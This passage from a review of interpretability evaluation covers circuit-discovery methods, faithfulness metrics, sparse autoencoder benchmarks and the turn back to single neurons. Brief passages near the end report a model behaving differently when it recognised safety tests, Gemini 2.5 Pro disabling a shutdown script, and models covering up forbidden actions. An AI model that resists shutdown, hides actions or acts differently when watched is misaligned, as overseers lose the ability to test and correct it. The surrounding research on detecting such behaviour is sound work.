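3. If the divergence grew by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

For example, with a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would delete an edge if replacing it raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.23, but would keep the edge if the divergence rose to 0.30.

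Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against circuits that other researchers had found by hand. They varied its threshold and plotted the share of published edges it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included. One task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 edges, all in the published circuit.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the thousands of separate patching runs with an estimate:

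change in the metric ≈ (corrupted signal − clean signal) × gradient of the metric at the clean signal

If a signal would fall from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is −1. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes these estimates for all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. It can miss an important edge if the gradient there is near zero, just as the gradient method can miss important pixels. A later variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients to reduce this problem.

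EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though EAP only estimates the effects of patching, while ACDC measures them. On a small model, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. ACDC's worse match therefore casts doubt on either its search or the published circuits.

There was good reason to doubt the published circuits as an answer key. Researchers had built them by running patching experiments and discarding whatever seemed not to matter. An algorithm that automates these experiments will tend to repeat their mistakes, and its score drops if it finds a real edge that people missed. Both papers acknowledged that the human circuits were imperfect, and Conmy and colleagues wrote that these circuits probably included unnecessary edges and left out more important ones.

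A circuit can also contain nearly all the components of the reference circuit and still be unfaithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in Wang's circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. These circuits may have scored poorly because they lacked a few connections between components.

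### One circuit, many scores

Faithfulness needs no answer key, but it does need an ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored Wang's circuit, changing one choice at a time:

- Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at specific word positions. Under the version of the test closest to that description, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full network did.
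- Replacing activations with ones from another sentence (resampling) gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though for edges the difference could have been chance.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only outside the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Computing the averages from more sentences raised it.

The order of averaging and scoring also affects the result. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the network and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and scoring each sentence first gave substantially higher results on their circuit.

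The scores behind the average also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the network's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can match the network on average even if it is far too strong on some sentences and too weak on others.

The choice of sentences has a similar effect. Miller and colleagues found higher scores when the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") than when it comes second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. A circuit found on sentences with the repeated name second scored −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other. A circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on them and −0.62 on three-person sentences. None of these circuits, which kept 5% of the edges, accounted well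 for the task.

Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrated this with a tiny network built to compute what fraction of the letters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the zero-ablation circuit, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the resampling circuit doesn't need the edge. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampling but graded their three algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, so the algorithms seemed to fail. All three recovered the resampling circuit perfectly when they were adjusted to work on edges and graded against it.

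This explains some of the disagreement between scores. Researchers need zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, but they can use mean ablation if they take that for granted. The order of averaging, however, does not correspond to any claim about the network.

### Testing circuits as hypotheses

A score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with three statistical tests that a circuit can fail:

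- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the testers have added to the circuit.

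The tests covered six circuits. Two were in transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program directly into a transformer's weights, so these circuits were already known. Another, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Test | Two compiled programs | Induction | Docstring | Name completion | Greater-than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
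| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. About 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang's finding that every head in the name-completion circuit matters, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

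A circuit can fail these tests and still have value. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. The equivalence test is also oddly strict, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the network but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the network on every input fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest can pass.

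Passing the equivalence and independence tests can also be weak evidence that a circuit is good. A circuit passes unless the data show a violation, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how often these tests miss a bad circuit.

A further experiment showed that damage from ablation is a poor guide by itself. Ablating the name-completion or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire network when the ablation replaced activations with ones from similar sentences, but not when it replaced them with zeros.

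All these tests evaluate one circuit at a time, and several different circuits may pass. In the example with two redundant sub-circuits, each is perfectly faithful on its own, and so are the two together. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem is widespread even in very small networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. A perfect score therefore does not show that a circuit is the only explanation, or the right one.

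### Planted circuits and a shared benchmark

As with attributions, researchers tried building models whose circuits they knew in advance. Tracr's compiled networks have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so they don't resemble trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, more realistic than Tracr's networks, to follow chosen circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of Wang's circuit.

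During training, Gupta and colleagues applied the interchange interventions of causal abstraction to both the transformer and the intended algorithm, and penalized the transformer when the two outputs differed. Components outside the planted circuit could still help compute the answer, so the researchers also penalized any change in the output when they swapped those components' activations.

InterpBench compared search methods on 16 of its models, which were trained to contain known circuits. When scored on components, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network it can switch off, and EAP-IG was a strong rival to ACDC. Plain EAP did poorly, although it had beaten ACDC when scored against published circuits. The ranking of search methods therefore depends on which circuits are used as the reference, and the planted circuits are the more trustworthy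 reference for these networks. They are still tied to one kind of ablation, because the training only stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output when activations are swapped. Those components can still make a constant contribution, which zero ablation would remove.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out to standardize the tests for ordinary language models. The name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It fixes the tasks (name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions), the models and the corrupted prompt that goes with each input. For a circuit C in a network N, it defines faithfulness as

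f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the full network scores 3, the ablated network −3 and the circuit 1.5, then f is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues argued that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help with a task, and others wanted every component that affects it, including those that do harm. The benchmark has a metric for each. Both cover circuits of all sizes, with k as the fraction of the network's edges that the circuit keeps:

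CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, where higher is better

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, where 0 is best

The benchmark estimates the areas by measuring f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The metrics can disagree. If one method's circuits have f = 1.2 at nearly every size and another's have f = 0.9, the first method scores better on CPR (about 1.2 versus 0.9), but the second scores better on CMD (about 0.1 versus 0.2) because its circuits behave more like the network.

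Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients, like EAP, and methods that learn which edges to keep did best at finding circuits. In a separate track, which tested methods for locating a variable inside the activations, distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, were no better than individual neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it trains on the kind of swap the benchmark uses for scoring.

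*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from a follow-up competition. For circuits, the effective techniques combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. For variables, nonlinear methods improved the scores substantially. These gains are harder to interpret because Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough nonlinear map can align almost any algorithm with almost any network.

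### When the worse circuit scores higher

A benchmark makes scores comparable, but the better of two circuits may still get the lower score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of components or edges, so neither had a size advantage.

Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. Its faithfulness, F, was the negative KL divergence between its output probabilities and the network's on 100 prompts. Its behavioral score, Q, was the share of its answers on 100 other prompts that matched the network's or, for the greater-than task, the share that were correct. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower Q had the higher F.

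They ran four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, four on pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the language-model tasks. The figures in parentheses are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with higher faithfulness in a misranked pair. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to edges.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
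| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% comes from the resampling column, where the losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different sources of replacement activations, for 300 runs. On tasks with one answer per run, each answer changes Q by a third of a point, so the average losses in that column equal about three to six answers. Because the pairs are so close and F and Q were measured on separate sets of 100 prompts, chance alone would reverse some rankings.

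Q is also open to question as a standard, because it always uses resampling, even when F uses averages or zeros. The last two columns therefore partly measure how well one kind of ablation predicts the results of another, and Miller and colleagues had already shown that these results can differ. If resampling distorts a circuit's behavior, it also distorts Q.

In the resampling column, F and Q use the same ablation but measure different things. Suppose a network gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 99% and 1%. The second circuit does better on Q because its top answer matches the network's, but the first does much better on F because its probabilities are almost identical to the network's. The first circuit seems at least as good an account of the network. Geng and colleagues recognized that the measures can disagree in this way, and argued that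 what matters is whether the disagreement leads to bad choices in practice.

Some evidence suggests that Q tracks the mechanism. The planted InterpBench circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%. Replacing 5% of the edges in Wang's circuit with random ones lowered its average Q from 99% to 94.7%, and replacing 20% lowered it to 66.2%. However, the published docstring circuit had a Q of only 34%.

Geng and colleagues also used the planted circuits to check faithfulness itself, by comparing them with altered versions of the same size. With resampling, faithfulness misranked at most 9.3% of these pairs on any of the ten models, and the average loss was always below 0.4 points. With zero ablation, it misranked 71.7% of the pairs on one model, with an average loss of 61.3 points. This is strong evidence against zero ablation on these models, although their training had prepared them only for swaps,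 and much weaker evidence against resampling.

Using several metrics did not remove the problem. On the language-model tasks, KL divergence, logit difference and a probability difference all gave the better score to the circuit with lower Q in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. The loss was at least five points in 144 of those cases.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blamed the misrankings on "context distortion". A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Ablation replaces these signals, so the components compute from unusual inputs. A circuit may then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements.

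To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and where the loss was at least half a point. They then restored some of the intact network's signals to both circuits, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. They tried restoring from 80% down to 5% of the groups of excluded connections, with ten random selections at each level. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

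That number is less conclusive than it seems, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts. A reader would also need to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Restoring 80% of the groups returns much of the network's own computation, which may include the answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledged that restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute, and they did not propose restoration as a new metric. The 60 cases that reversed at the 5% level are better evidence. The first successful selection in those cases typically restored the inputs to a single component, so the ranking depended on a few replaced signals. The circuit with higher Q still may not have been closer to the true mechanism, since a circuit can produce correct answers through a different mechanism.

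### Error bars

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addressed the more basic problem that researchers often report these scores without any margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1 averaged over n independent tests, the simplest interval in the paper extends

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

on either side, where δ is the accepted risk of missing the true average. With 100 tests and a 5% risk, that is 0.14. The formula assumes the worst about how much scores vary, and comparing two circuits on the same inputs can be far more precise.

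It also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when the results look good. Asiaee therefore proposed intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them, including a version that narrows faster when the scores vary little. On name-completion circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, 2,000 tests gave a margin of about 0.005 with this version and 0.070 with a simpler one.

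The intervals measure only sampling error, and Asiaee stated that they cannot show whether a metric captures the mechanism. The experiment ran the network on corrupted sentences, restored the chosen heads' activations from the original sentences, and measured how much of the correct behavior returned. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4%, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. But those three heads copy the name to the output, and their restored activations already contained the result of the earlier steps, so the score, though precise, does not show that three heads can do the task.

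## Sparse autoencoders and the turn to practical usefulness, 2023 to 2026

Most of the circuits described so far are made up of attention heads and the connections between them. The smallest ready-made part of a network is the single neuron, but many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and letting the concepts overlap. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts in a network's activations before they can study them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became a popular tool for this, and researchers needed new metrics to evaluate it.

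### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the activations of one layer of a larger model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version. If x is an activation (a list of numbers), the SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first line turns x into a much longer list, h, in which ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Researchers call the entries of h latents. The second line rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, one for each latent that is not zero. Training adjusts the constants W and b to minimize

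‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by λ. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The latents add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training pushes the SAE toward the second, which has only one active latent. If that latent is active only on texts about bridges, a researcher labels it "bridges".

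The first metrics came straight from this training objective. One was the average number of active latents, written L0, and another was the reconstruction error. A third, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers 7.6/8, or 95%, even though the model's loss has risen by a fifth. The score overstates the quality of the reconstruction because zeroing an activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

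For several years, researchers judged a new SAE design mainly by whether it reconstructed activations better at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could in theory assign a separate latent to every activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with only one latent active at a time but explain nothing.

Training an SAE to use few latents can also make some of them misleading. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "mammal" and another for "pig", so a text about a pig activates both. If the pig latent's direction also carries the information that a pig is a mammal, the mammal latent can stay off, and the reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent. The mammal latent then means "mammal, except pigs", although every text that activates it is about mammals. This is called feature absorption. For example, a latent that seems to detect words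 starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

### Scores for written descriptions

None of these metrics measures whether a person can understand a latent. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated a test of this for neurons. A language model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a description of it. Using only that description, a model then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

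Later that year, Huang and colleagues gave the same descriptions two stricter tests. If a neuron represents a concept, it should respond to every text that refers to the concept and to no others, and changing its activation should change how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions that had seemed most certain had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second. A description can fail these tests and still correlate well with the neuron's activity. For example, "cities" may predict much of a neuron's behavior on ordinary text even if the neuron also responds to football clubs.

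Researchers who moved on to SAEs mostly kept the automated descriptions but scored them with methods that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Both methods test the description against when the latent is active, without changing anything in the model to see whether the latent affects the model's output.

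### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a randomization test to SAEs, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several altered versions of the same models:

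- In two versions, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. One of these kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.
- Another version was the model as it stood before any training.
- As a control, the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

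A language model with 70 billion weights described 100 latents from each SAE and then judged the examples in the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the judge rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The reconstruction metrics were also often similar. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

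In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier Anthropic result, in which scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The test was therefore less informative for larger models.

A random network can still get good scores because it preserves information about its input. The token "dog" produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find a latent for "dog", and a judge can recognize that latent from its description. The description is correct even though the network has not learned anything. Zhang and Bowman had found the same problem with probes on untrained networks.

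Heap and colleagues conceded that an SAE might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. But when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, they found a difference that the standard scores had missed. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract concepts, while latents in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. SAEs had thus found something more in the trained models, which the average description score alone could not show.

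Language may also be an unusually easy case for a random network. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggested that language differs because its concepts are already sparse in the input. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

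### Eight metrics for 200 autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues tried to find out whether the usual metrics predict anything a user would care about. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight metrics:

| Metric | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still works with the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent is active |
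| Feature absorption | Whether a latent has unexplained gaps |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a given concept |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan and leave its people speaking French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class affects the detection of that class only |
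| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares other knowledge |

SAEs that scored better on the old metrics, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably score better on the others. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE. It did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction, but in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents it came first on five of the eight metrics, and its lead grew with the size of the SAE.

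The benchmark ranks SAEs against each other but was not built to show that they are worth using. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but they kept those tasks to cover many different properties.

### SAEs against simple baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on comparing SAEs with simpler methods. They argued that nobody has the true list of a language model's concepts, so the best available evidence for SAEs would be an advantage on a practical task that is hard to fake. They chose probing because, if latents correspond to concepts, a probe that reads a few latents should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one that reads the raw activations.

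They collected 113 data sets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, and trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, applied to the raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best one. Selecting on validation data avoided picking, from many SAEs, whichever did best on the test data, which could have overstated how well SAEs work. They then compared the test scores of a practitioner who has SAE probes with those of one who does not. Adding a method can lower the test score, because the new method may win on the validation data by luck.

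With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. In some of these conditions the practitioner chose the SAE probe on up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve. When the researchers corrupted the labels, or tested probes on altered text such as sentences with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, plain logistic regression again did better on average.

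One advantage of an SAE probe is that people can read what its inputs mean. In a task about recognizing the phrase "living room", one latent was described as "mentions of living rooms" and another concerned objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's AUC on altered text by 0.024. SAEs also looked promising for finding mislabeled data and misleading cues, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simple methods.

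In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. They took 500 concepts per task, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE latents, and tested how well each method made a model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores 0, while one rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, although both sets of ratings add up to 4.

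Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. AxBench also tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text, including difficult cases where a related word appears in another sense. Methods such as difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, did best at detection. SAEs were not competitive on either test. Among methods that change activations, only a new one that Wu and colleagues had invented came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering.

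The comparison is fair for someone choosing how to steer a model, but it is less informative about whether SAE latents are real. The competing methods learned each concept from up to 144 labeled examples, while the SAEs had found their latents without labels. An SAE could also fail because a latent's published label was wrong, even if the latent represented something else well.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up this possibility in *Steering LLMs?*, which they describe as a partial rebuttal. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the latents, SAEs came close on AxBench to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. With only its interpretability-based parts, the procedure still found latents whose effects matched their labels. So the SAE's directions were better than the original result had suggested, and much of the failure came from choosing and labelling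 them. But the supervised version needs labelled data, and the main reason to train an SAE was to find concepts without it.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but in March 2025 it published negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) later explained the decision more fully. The team had reduced reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity but did not know what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely valuable but seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody could tell how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with less error could be used for.

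The team learned more from tests that could prove its expectations wrong. It had predicted that a probe based on readable latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The team's findings are not entirely independent of the probing study, since Nanda, Engels and another team member were among its co-authors.

Nanda and colleagues lowered the priority of SAEs because the benefits did not seem to justify how much the field was investing in them. They still credit SAEs with finding things nobody had been looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person, or a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a data set for it rather than using an SAE.

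The wider proposal was to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. In the main example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering method, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner directions.

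*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of detail. Lindsey mostly cites new needs, rather than the disappointing SAE results behind DeepMind's decision. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic also had to investigate real incidents in which its models attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

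SAEs remained in use after these decisions. By February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire had withdrawn the demo and API it announced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. However, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented a new kind of SAE and called SAEs in general a valuable tool.

### The case against judging by usefulness

A method can win a practical test without explaining how the model works, as prompting did in AxBench's steering comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation highlighter raised the same problem for attributions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods must compete with black-box methods despite their extra overhead, so the work that survives is whatever wins, whether or not it produced any understanding. It also argues that there is no stable compromise between usefulness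 and understanding, and that researchers should commit to one of them.

The DeepMind team accepts part of this and sees it as a reason to use the simplest method available. When its model Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in a test, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining the network's internals, and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A method that examines the internals would have scored no better here, but it might still help when the written reasoning is misleading.

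A practical test can also be a poor proxy for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal.

The other objection is that understanding may take a long time to become useful. In the discussion of the DeepMind article, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues thought the critics might be right about the largest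 breakthroughs and reported disagreement within their own team. They wanted some researchers to continue with basic science, but expected too many to choose it because it is more appealing. They suggested exploring freely for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with any task.

They also argued that a practical task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can predict what a model will do if an explanation is correct, or look for a goal that others have hidden in the model, as in a blind audit. This answers part of the objection, because prompting cannot outperform other methods on every such test. The argument also helps to interpret the SAE results. When an SAE probe performs worse than logistic regression, the latents may still correspond to real concepts, since a probe with enough labeled examples may not need them. The failed prediction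 about unfamiliar data is more damaging, because the prediction followed from the claim that the latents were the right units.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers had turned from neurons to SAE features because neurons seemed too tangled to study, but in 2026 several groups questioned that judgment. Mueller and colleagues had already found in their circuit benchmark that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating a variable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers between its attention layers) describe its computation as sparsely as SAEs do. They used these neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

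The most ambitious claim came in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Cammarata of Goodfire. The paper examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The earlier automated project at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

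The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and use different definitions, so most of the gap between them cannot be credited to better networks. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one function that has grown, since each step follows from the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two. Cammarata calls the figure a broad pointer and advises against reading it too precisely.

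In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the argument firmer measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. First they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Then they had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

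- A judge with only the description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- They switched a neuron off and put in the activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- The descriptions were good enough for writing texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

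The repair test is the strongest of these, because it checks whether the described behavior can replace the neuron's actual behavior inside the model. The descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 had failed on causal effects. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, since random text is an easy contrast. A description such as "Colorado" would succeed even if the neuron also responded to other mountain states, and AxBench used related words in other senses to catch such mistakes. Heap and colleagues' results suggest scoring descriptions of neurons in a randomized copy of the model as a further check.

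In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's computation rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes two unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, but its output has the single effect of making the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

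By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't count neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. The study also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

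### What the neuron metrics leave out

The case for neurons thus rests on the same three kinds of measurement as the early case for SAEs, and critics found gaps in all of them. They measure how few units are active, how much of the model's performance is preserved, and how well a language model can describe each unit.

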